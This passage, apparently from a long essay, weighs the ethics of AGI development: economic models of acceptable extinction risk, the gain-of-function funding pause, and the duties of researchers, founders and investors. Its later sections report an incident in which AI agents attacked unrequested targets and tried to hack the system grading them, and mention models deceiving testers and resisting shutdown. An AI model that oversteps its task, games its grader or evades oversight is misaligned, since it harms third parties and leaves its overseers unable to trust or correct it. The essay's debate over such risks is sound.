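Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, objected more broadly to precaution in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He argued that a rule against imposing serious risks without proof of safety would forbid almost everything, including inaction, because every option carries risks. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he defended a narrower rule that gives special weight to catastrophic harms but also counts the cost of avoiding them and any new dangers the precautions create.

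Even under that rule, delay can be the wrong choice. About 62 million people die every year. If AGI would prevent even a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean more than six million deaths that AGI would have prevented. Critics can answer that this benefit is as speculative as the danger, and that extinction would also rule out any future recovery. They can also point out that one percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent, on average, to about 80 million deaths among people now alive, or all the deaths in the world over roughly 16 months. This comparison counts the death of a child and of a 90-year-old equally. Counting years of life instead would make delay look less harmful, because most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would kill people of every age.

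### How much risk is growth worth?

Economists have tried to work out how much danger the benefits of AI could justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a planner who decides how long humanity should use an AI that makes income grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The planner can switch the AI off at any time, which ends the danger.

The answer depends on how much extra income improves people's lives. Jones sets the value of a year of life today at about six times a year's consumption. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, then wellbeing is 6 + log(*c*), where *c* is income and starts at 1. Another year of growth adds 0.10 to wellbeing, so the planner should continue until wellbeing reaches 10, when 0.10 is only 1% of the total. That takes 40 years. People are then about 55 times richer, but the chance that everyone dies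 before that point is one in three.

If extra income matters less as people get richer, the planner is far more cautious. For example, if wellbeing is 7 − 1/*c*, it starts at the same level but can never exceed 7. The planner then stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have run a risk of about 4%. Even infinite wealth would raise wellbeing by only a sixth from today's level, so it could never justify a risk of more than one in seven. If the danger were 2% a year instead of 1%, the planner would not use the AI at all under either assumption.

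These results are useful mainly because they show how sensitive the decision is to small changes in risk. No survey could reliably detect a doubling of a small annual risk, yet that doubling changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none. Jones also assumes that the planner knows the risk and can switch the AI off, and neither is true of AGI. If an AI could resist being switched off, 40 years of growth would be even less worth the risk.

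Jones finds that people should accept much more danger if AI also helps them live longer. For example, if people have a 1% chance of dying each year and discount the future by another 1% a year, their remaining years are worth 50 years today. If AI halved the death rate, those years would be worth about 67, so accepting a one-in-four chance of immediate death in exchange would leave people no worse off. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does, so promoters who talk about curing diseases have a better argument than those who talk about economic growth.

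Jones (2025) also finds, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI's dangers could be justified even for people who care nothing about future generations. In the United States that would be about $300 billion a year. By comparison, the country gave up about 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

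### Bostrom on the cost of delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that safety matters far more than speed, even though delay would be an enormous loss. He calculated that if our descendants could settle the nearby galaxies, every second of delay would lose the equivalent of more than 100 trillion potential lives. But the galaxies will last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would use up less than 1% of the time available, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years.

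That conclusion relies on counting people who may never exist. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead asks what would be best for people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", with ageing as the condition. In his simplest calculation, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it if it doesn't kill everyone. Building it would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

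The calculation behind that figure leaves out, for example, the possibility that the thousandth year of a life is worth less than the fortieth, so it does not show that a 97% risk is acceptable. Bostrom adds such considerations in later models, where even high probabilities of catastrophe are still often worth accepting. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Haggstrom, a 58-year-old who fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, calls the acceleration that Bostrom favours "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is one of the people whose interests the calculation is supposed to serve. Whether people like him have agreed to the risk is a separate question, and a surgeon would have to ask it before operating.

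Even on Bostrom's terms, it can make sense to wait. About 0.75% of people die each year, so roughly that share would miss the benefits if they came a year later. If the current risk of catastrophe is 20%, waiting another year is worth it for people now alive as long as it lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Safety researchers might well manage that while the risk is high and easy improvements remain. Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and then pausing before putting it fully into use. But a developer that paused with superintelligence almost ready would do so just when its rivals had most reason to overtake it.

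*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out what would be best for the world as a whole, including future generations, and Bostrom warns readers of this. Those considerations made him favour safety so strongly in 2003. A promoter who uses the 2026 paper to justify haste therefore needs a reason to ignore future people.

What is good for whoever makes the decision can also differ from what is good for everyone alive. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take even bigger risks. An elderly investor hoping for a cure for ageing would lose less from a catastrophe than a child would, and more from each year of delay.

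### What waiting is worth

People can also wait, find out more and then decide whether to go ahead. Suppose again that success is worth 1 and a catastrophe −5, and that the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 20%.

The average chance of disaster is 10.5%, so going ahead now is worth 0.895 − (5 × 0.105) = 0.37. By the usual rule, that is a good gamble. Suppose a study would reveal the true figure. If it is 1%, going ahead is worth 0.99 − 0.05 = 0.94. If it is 20%, going ahead is worth 0.80 − 1.00 = −0.20, so it is better to stop and get 0. Before the study, the two figures are equally likely, so waiting for the result and then deciding is worth 0.47.

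But waiting for the study reduces the plan's value. If it reduces it by a tenth, the plan is worth 0.42, which is still better than going now. If it reduces it by a quarter, the plan is worth only 0.35, and going now is better. The two options are equal when waiting reduces the value by about 21%.

The extra value of waiting, called option value, comes entirely from the chance to stop, so someone who would go ahead whatever the study found would gain nothing by waiting for it. A developer that has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power may already have given up much of that chance. The study also has no value if its possible results would all lead to the same decision. If the two possible risks were 1% and 10%, for example, going ahead would be justified either way, because both are below the 17% limit.

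Real studies can also be wrong. If this one had a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer, waiting would be worth only 0.41 before accounting for delay. Delay would reduce that by a tenth, making waiting almost exactly as good as going ahead now. If the study had a 20% chance of being wrong, even a bad result would not justify stopping, so there would be no reason to wait for it. Critics who want a pause therefore have to say what people would learn during it and how reliable the answer would be.

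The example favours promoters by assuming that a catastrophe is only five times as bad as success is good. If it were 50 times as bad, going now would be worth −4.36, while waiting for a perfect study would be worth 0.22, even after the delay reduced the value by a tenth. People should therefore accept a longer delay to learn about a catastrophe when it would be worse.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models a less stark choice, in which businesses can adopt a new technology gradually. The technology, such as generative AI, makes many industries more productive but may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some of the industries that have adopted it can't go back to the old technology. People become more confident that it is safe as time passes without a disaster.

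Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. When the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, society should adopt it more slowly if it improves faster, because a disaster would do more harm. Unregulated businesses adopt it too quickly if they don't bear all of the damage themselves. Applying the same restrictions to every industry would help but generally wouldn't be enough, because some uses are more dangerous than others.

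This is a good argument against rushing AI into every part of the economy, but it applies less well to extinction, because in the model people survive the disaster and can respond to it. Legal liability has the same limit. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance, but nobody could sue after an extinction. An absence of disasters is reassuring only if the technology stays much the same, so we can learn little about a superintelligence from years of safe experience with chatbots.

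### Can people learn without building?

Goertzel's best argument against delay was that people would learn how AGI behaves only by building early versions of it. If he was right, lives would be lost during a pause and researchers would learn nothing from it. That was a serious objection in 2010, but researchers now have many capable systems to study. The Claude agent's behaviour in the safety test shows how much they can learn from an existing model. They could go on testing such models for years without training a more powerful one.

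Research on existing models would not teach researchers everything, because a method that controls today's models might fail on a smarter one. Christiano doubts that any single current method has better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence. Patel summarizes the hope as AI systems finding the solution while they are rapidly improving, but people would then be learning at the most dangerous time. If safety research on existing models eventually stopped producing results, waiting longer would be less useful, and there would be a better case for cautiously building a slightly stronger model.

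Waiting can also be useful even when it doesn't reduce uncertainty. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks would take at least a few months and perhaps a year. According to Constantin, Christiano says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic and could have taken most of the companies' work on algorithms. If developers fixed their security first, they could slow down later with less fear that a thief would race ahead. He admits that few people share his view, but his proposal, unlike many calls for a pause, has a clear purpose and an end point.

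*Radical Optionality* similarly argues that both optimists and pessimists about AI should act now to improve governments' ability to respond. This keeps options open and sacrifices little. It would not delay anyone's cure, and it would make stopping more realistic if the dangers turned out to be serious.

### The pause on virus research

The United States government has tried pausing its funding of gain-of-function research that makes viruses more infectious or deadly until people had studied the risks. Scientists do this research to learn how viruses might evolve. In 2011, two teams announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said such work would help people prepare for a pandemic, and critics feared that an accident could start one, but neither side could reliably estimate the odds.

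In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, the White House announced that it would stop funding work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals by the respiratory route. It asked other funders to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, though the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later allowed about half to resume.

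The government used the three-year delay to study the danger. The NIH hired a company, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits, and its report ran to about a thousand pages. The researchers used existing records and computer models of outbreaks, so they did not need to make any new viruses. But there was so little good information on laboratory accidents and human error that they mostly compared altered viruses with ordinary ones instead of estimating the absolute risk of a pandemic, which was still unknown when the delay ended.

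The pause did change how the government made decisions. In 2016 its advisers concluded that most gain-of-function research was not especially risky, but that a small part of it needed much closer review. When the NIH ended the pause in December 2017, the health department began requiring a panel to weigh the risks and benefits of these riskier proposals before they could be funded. Critics complained that the panel worked in secret, and only a handful of proposals reached it in the following years. The argument continued, and in May 2025 the White House again suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research while officials wrote a new policy.

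The pause is an encouraging precedent for AGI in some ways. A funder stopped before a catastrophe, without proof that one was likely, and started again under stricter rules. The pause also caused fairly little disruption, because it affected only a few projects and the rest of virus research continued. A pause on frontier AI would be far more disruptive, and no single funder could impose it by withholding money. But the government could recognize without an agreed probability that it was funding work it didn't understand well enough, and someone raising money for AGI can do the same.

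## What do researchers and company founders owe, when many people contribute?

Someone can accept that AGI is coming too fast and still ask why they should do anything about it. Thousands of people are helping to build it, and hardly any of them could produce or prevent it alone. Each of them could conclude that their own part makes no difference. That reasoning seems sound, but it must be wrong, because it would mean that nobody has a duty to prevent a catastrophe they are all helping to cause.

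So many officials shape a government policy that, when it does harm, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article. He thought each official should be judged separately, by what that official had contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it. He preferred this to blaming the person in charge, who may have known little about the decision, or the whole organisation, which lets everyone in it off lightly.

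This is harder to do for AGI than for a government department. The contributors work for rival companies and investment funds, most of them have never met, and no chain of command connects them.

### Taking part and sharing responsibility

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, in which more than a thousand Allied bombers killed about 25,000 people. The city would have burned even if any one crew had stayed behind, so no airman could see his own bombs as decisive. Kutz still holds each airman accountable, because each intentionally did his part in something they were doing together. He argues that people are accountable for what they join in, even if their own share makes no difference to the outcome.

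A researcher at an AGI company has also joined a joint project, but the crews meant to burn the city, while nobody at the company means to cause a catastrophe. The staff are together building a very powerful machine before anyone knows how to control it, so they can be complicit in taking that risk even if they hope it turns out well. This argument applies best to people who know what the project involves. Kutz found it much harder to explain accountability for harms without a joint project, such as the damage that millions of consumers did to the ozone layer.

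The political philosopher Iris Marion Young asked in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) what people who buy clothes owe to the workers who make them in sweatshops. She thought blaming shoppers was usually a mistake, since they break no rules and intend no harm. But their purchases help keep the system going, so she argued that they share a responsibility to change it, which they can meet only by acting with others. How much each person should do depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to organise.

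On Young's account, someone who has done nothing blameworthy can still have a duty. Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to Young's book that people who keep neglecting such a duty must at some point deserve blame. She seems right, and her point matters more for AGI than for sweatshops, because after an extinction no one would be left to blame anyone. People therefore have to hold one another to account beforehand.

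### Five people and one funding round

Together these accounts suggest four grounds for giving one person a heavier duty than another. Thompson and Kutz point to what people contribute and what they know. Young adds people's power to change the outcome and what they gain from the status quo, which she calls privilege.

Suppose an AGI company raises $500 million and is then worth $2.5 billion. The founder owns 20% of it. A staff researcher has found a training method that is as useful as 10% more computing power, or about three weeks of progress by the earlier calculation. An outside forecaster has predicted AGI by 2030, and the founder puts the date on a slide. A venture investor supplies half the money and joins the board. Some of that investor's money comes from a pension fund, and $20 of it belongs to a saver who has never heard of the company.

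| Person | Contribution | Knowledge | Power | Gain if the company's value rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | The company and the pitch | Plans and test results | Can change the plan or call off the round | $4.5 billion |
| Researcher, with 0.04% of the shares | Three weeks of progress | Sees the models daily | Can object, warn others or leave | $9 million |
| Forecaster | A date that may persuade investors | Knows the field but not the company | Can correct the pitch in public | Nothing directly |
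| Venture investor | $250 million | What the founder discloses, and whatever else they ask for | Can attach conditions and vote on the board | $2.25 billion for the fund |
| Pension saver | $20 | Almost nothing | Can write to the pension fund | $180 |

The founder and the saver are easy to place, because the founder ranks at or near the top on every ground and the saver near the bottom. The other three are harder. The researcher may have seen a model deceive its testers, while the investor, who could delay the next payment, has seen only slides. It makes more sense to give the researcher a duty to tell people who can act, and the investor a duty to ask, than to base duties on knowledge alone. That would put the heaviest duty on someone who can't stop the project.

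Basing responsibility on knowledge also seems to penalise people for learning, since a researcher who reads about the dangers takes on more responsibility than a colleague who avoids the subject. The remedy is to count what people could have found out with reasonable effort. Matuschak wrote that he had long regarded AI risk as "someone else's problem", much as he regarded the spread of nuclear weapons. He reconsidered when he began to have ideas for products that would use the models. It seems fair to expect someone to look into the risks at that point.

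Over time, how much someone contributed to a danger can stop matching their power to reduce it. A researcher who has handed over a training method can't take it back by resigning. A safety tester who joined last week may be able to block a release, despite having added nothing to the danger.

Benefit is the least reliable of the four. A patient with a fatal disease may have more to gain from AGI than the founder has, but it would be perverse to say the patient therefore owes more. And if the founder gave away all his shares, the company would be just as dangerous. Large gains don't show who is best placed to act, but they are a good reason to make someone pay for safety research, and a reason for others to be wary of that person's judgement about the danger.

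What people contributed and knew matters most in judging how much blame they would deserve, while power matters most in deciding who should act now. The forecaster, for example, does nothing wrong by publishing an honest estimate. But if she also gave a 10% chance of catastrophe and the founder left it off the slide, she has the knowledge and standing to object, and could do so by email.

What people owe is also limited by how much they would have to give up to act. Matuschak thought that taking no part in designing systems with these models might mean more or less giving up his career. A founder would lose more money by stopping than an employee would, but can usually bear the loss better.

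### If I don't, someone else will

The researcher might reply that the company would find someone just as good within three months. How easily other investors could replace one investor's money depends on markets, but whether being replaceable excuses anyone is a moral question.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined such excuses in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In one example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concluded that when many small acts add up to a harm, each person is responsible for a share of it, even if that share is too small to detect. An employee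 therefore can't escape responsibility just by belonging to a large team.

Glover was more sympathetic to the excuse that somebody else would do the same thing. If the result really would be identical, he saw no objection to the act based on its consequences. But he thought people use this excuse too readily because they ignore side effects, such as how one person's refusal encourages others. He also considered Alexander Solzhenitsyn's idea that lies may rule the world, but a person can refuse to let them come through him. Glover was wary of this because someone who follows it may care more about staying blameless than about the victims.

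The researcher's resignation would change the outcome slightly, because of the side effects and the three-month gap. Even a tiny difference could matter when the stakes are this large. If resigning had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing human extinction, it would save about 8,000 lives on average. So one person's choice could matter, but this doesn't show that the researcher should leave, because the same calculation could support staying to work on safety.

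Bernard Williams had already described a harder case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the work more zealously. George should take the job if only the consequences matter. Williams objected that this reasoning treats George as merely a means to good results and asks him to set aside the convictions he has built his life on. AI researchers are often in a similar position, since whoever replaces a safety-minded person may well be less careful.

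Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. This is the strongest reply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google if each says that the others would carry on without it. Each may be right, but development would be much slower if all three stopped, so they can't all use the others as an excuse. Parfit's argument suggests that they owe a serious effort to stop or slow down together, though it doesn't show that one of them should stop alone, which might achieve nothing.

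### Joseph Rotblat and the bomb

The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat came to Los Alamos in early 1944 to work on the atomic bomb. He had decided to help because he feared that German scientists might build a bomb first, and he thought that only the threat of retaliation would keep Hitler from using it. By his own account, written four decades later, he was shocked that March when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project. He left on Christmas Eve, and historians generally regard him as the only scientist to quit the project for reasons of conscience.

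Many of Rotblat's colleagues had started with the same fear of Germany, and they stayed after the reason for that fear was gone. He recalled that the most common explanation they gave was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or worried about their careers.

His departure didn't noticeably delay the bomb, which the project tested less than seven months later. It didn't persuade anyone either, because he had agreed to tell his colleagues he was leaving for personal reasons. He had far more influence afterwards. He signed the 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned of nuclear war, and helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

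Rotblat could check his excuse against the facts, and he acted when it no longer held. An AI researcher is unlikely to get such clear news, because OpenAI's rivals exist, publish their results, and won't all give up at once. But anyone who works on AGI because of a rival can still say in advance what would remove that reason, such as an agreement that outsiders can verify. Without some such condition, they can keep using the rival as an excuse indefinitely, as many people at Los Alamos did.

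### Leaving Anthropic, or staying

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. For three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, he had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), quotes posts in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He thought the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

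Coxon's work had contributed directly to what he feared, and a researcher in his position had little power over company policy. But he could stop contributing and tell people what he knew, and he did both. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but his complaint was about what a race would eventually force it to do.

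In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against personal attacks. But he argued that Coxon could testify only to what people inside the two companies believed, and was guessing about whether humanity would survive the decade, since working there didn't make him an authority on that. Fortune (2026) counted at least four occasions since 2023 on which more senior people had given much the same warning.

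Unusually, a senior colleague publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes his reply that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

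State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) notes that he considered the risk from current models low but feared future systems that could improve themselves. In his essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he had also lowered his estimate of the chance that pretraining alone would produce a model with dangerous goals of its own, from 5–10% to 1–5%.

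Hubinger's earlier posts help explain why he stays. On LessWrong, where he writes as evhub, he described finding Anthropic's safety mistakes as a core responsibility of his team and asked readers what the company should do differently. On the EA Forum, he called Anthropic "very good", while reminding readers that he worked there. If his team can find a fault that others would miss, and the company acts on it, his staying makes people safer. In Kutz's terms he is still taking part in the project, so his defence depends on the company acting on what his team finds, because testing that managers can ignore reassures outsiders without protecting them.

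The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the case for working at Anthropic more fully when he joined in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI, Claude. He gave a double-digit probability that AI would destroy humanity's future, and he thought there was a serious chance that Anthropic would play an important role in that. He did not believe that the benefits of superintelligence currently justified the risk, and he wrote that the only viable justification for trying to build it was that someone else might do so anyway. He thought that in a wiser world, nobody would let any of the companies trying to build it continue.

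He joined Anthropic because he thought his own work would help, which mattered more to him than whether the company did good overall. He thought it probably did, since he felt worse about a world without it. But he took the risk of complicity seriously, and worried that people would read his joining as an endorsement and that his salary and shares would distort his judgement. So he published his disagreements with the company before he started, kept the right to write freely about anything except his work there, and planned his finances so that he could afford to leave.

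These precautions deal well with the risk that a job will change someone's mind. They do less to address the concern about contributing to AGI development, because improving Claude's character probably makes it a better product as well as a safer one. Carlsmith's argument also depends on Anthropic stopping if that becomes the right thing to do, and he wished he were more confident that it would.

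Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team but stayed in the field. When he published *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) about two weeks later, he was about to join METR, an independent organisation that tests AI companies' systems. He argued that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. At METR he could use what he had learned without helping Anthropic to compete. Moving to an independent evaluator suits safety researchers better than people with Coxon's skills, and it works only if the companies give evaluators enough access.

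### Proposals to slow down together

In July 2026 more than a thousand staff at the leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic and five of Anthropic's seven co-founders. The request was modest, since signing the letter didn't commit anyone to slowing down.

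Amodei went further four days after Coxon's resignation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that developers must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable, for two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to help build its own successors, so its capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control it. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

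He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they are keeping to them.

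Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when studying the available models to learn about dangerous AI was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026 the models were capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The next day, according to paddo, he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." They agreed about the danger, but only Coxon was open to a ban.

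In November he also proposed legislation. The principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) include compulsory testing and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also acknowledged a problem with Anthropic's strategy. The company hopes its example will make rivals more careful, which works best when it is ahead, but being ahead also speeds up the field.

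Amodei says the example spreads mainly through recruitment. He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices persuaded them, and those companies then take more interest in those practices. If he is right, resignations should work the same way, because an employer that competes for careful researchers has a reason to listen when one leaves and explains why.

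At the end of November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that the limits would rise over time, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

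Any such agreement needs a way to measure models' ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always chose between ten equally likely next words would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would score lower. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is a single number that companies can compare.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought that limiting perplexity would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. This training can make a model much better at hacking without making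 it better at predicting text. The limit could then encourage a dangerous kind of training, since models that learn from scores may also learn to cheat to raise them. Amodei reported that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to hack the system that graded them.

Kaplan's objections are good reasons to look for a better measure, perhaps a set of tests that evaluators keep secret, but not to delay an agreement until someone finds a perfect one. He took a small but useful step by publishing the figures, which gave OpenAI information it could use.

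### Asking for restraint while raising money

Anthropic filed its prospectus the month after Amodei called for a slower pace, and it sold its shares in November. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing its share sale while telling people about a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf doubted that the industry should police itself at all.

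Amodei has a reasonable defence. A rich person can campaign for higher taxes without sending the government extra money, because one person's gift would change little and a law would bind everyone. Similarly, if Anthropic stopped on its own, it would leave the race to companies that worry less about the dangers. On Young's account, people meet a shared responsibility by organising others, and a chief executive does that when he asks Congress to regulate his own company.

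But unlike the taxpayer's campaign, Anthropic's fundraising adds to the problem that a slower pace is meant to solve. The money helps pay for more computing power, and the company's large spending commitments give its shareholders a reason to oppose slowing down. The comparison would be closer if the rich person campaigned for the tax while taking out loans that she could repay only if the campaign failed.

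Some of the money is also for AI's improvement of itself, which Amodei wants to slow down. In September he wrote that it must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". Yet weeks later, by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic was staking its future on automating AI research. It may be possible to do this carefully, but investors were paying for it to be done quickly.

So a founder who calls for restraint meets only part of their duty, the demand that people with power should try to change what everyone does. The call doesn't cancel the contribution the founder makes in the meantime. Altman's willingness to forgo superintelligence, for example, doesn't make OpenAI's current models any safer. Outsiders also have to check whom the proposed limits would restrain. In 2022 Altman wanted to make it harder for new efforts to get funded, and a limit that only newcomers had trouble meeting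 would do that without slowing the leaders.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". That fairly describes a founder who asks for rules and keeps raising money. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise depends on a belief only the company can examine, and the company would have a financial incentive worth hundreds of billions of dollars not to change its mind. A founder who means to stop at some point can name a test result that would trigger the stop, let outside evaluators judge whether it has occurred, and tell investors about this commitment before they invest.

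## What do investors owe?

Investors can ask founders for commitments like these, and are most likely to get them before handing over the money. An investor who fears AGI can also refuse to fund it, buy shares and give the profits to safety research, or hold shares and press the company to change. How much any of this achieves depends mainly on how badly the company needs that investor.

### Two answers to the same offer

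In 2021 Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, declined to invest in Anthropic's first funding round because he didn't want to endorse the company. Jaan Tallinn, who was also worried about AI, led the round.

Dai's refusal didn't stop Anthropic from raising its $124 million, and it very probably cost him a fortune. But it avoided giving other investors the impression that he thought the company was safe. Outsiders rarely hear of private refusals, because investors announce the rounds they join but not the ones they turn down. This makes well-informed people look keener on these companies than they are. An investor who refuses can correct this by publicly explaining the decision at the time.

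Tallinn also backed DeepMind, and has said he invested in AI companies partly to be a voice of concern inside them. In March 2023, less than two years after leading Anthropic's funding round, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The next month he told Semafor that it was good to have a company focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation". He also said he wasn't sure anyone should be doing such dangerous work.

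It is hard to identify a decision that Tallinn changed at either company, though private advice leaves little public record. His money did help Anthropic get started. A founder can usually make room for another investor, which weakens the argument that an investor like him is taking the place of a less careful one. Tallinn also stood to gain financially. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* names him among the early backers who could benefit from the share sale. This is a reason not to treat his investment as a disinterested judgment of Anthropic's safety, though it doesn't show that he invested for the money.

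### A board seat for $30 million

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, tried more deliberately to steer a developer. In March 2017 it announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then purely a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board to help oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected this partnership to do more good than the money. It also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

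Karnofsky had a vote on OpenAI's board for about four years. In that time OpenAI set up a company that could pay investors, took $1 billion from Microsoft and built GPT-3. He may have made OpenAI more careful, but his seat didn't prevent it from becoming a commercial competitor in the kind of race he had reason to fear.

He left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year, though not as Open Philanthropy's representative. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he came back. Many had expected to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

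OpenAI's directors had full legal authority over the company when they fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but they could not enforce the decision against the combined wishes of the staff and the largest investor. Lawyers who reviewed the firing for OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, so it doesn't show what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous project.

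Open Philanthropy got a real vote because its grant of $10 million a year was a lot of money to OpenAI in 2017. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, more than 400 times the whole grant. An investor who wants lasting influence needs terms that still apply after richer investors arrive. For example, a contract could require the company to stop training if its models fail a named test, and let an outside evaluator decide whether they failed. Even a contract like this would be hard to enforce if the staff could leave together and continue the work elsewhere.

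### Giving the profits away

Buying existing shares in an AI company gives it almost no help, so an investor could donate the profits to safety research without doing much to speed up AGI. An early investor does help the company, and has to hope that donating the profits later will do more good than the investment did harm.

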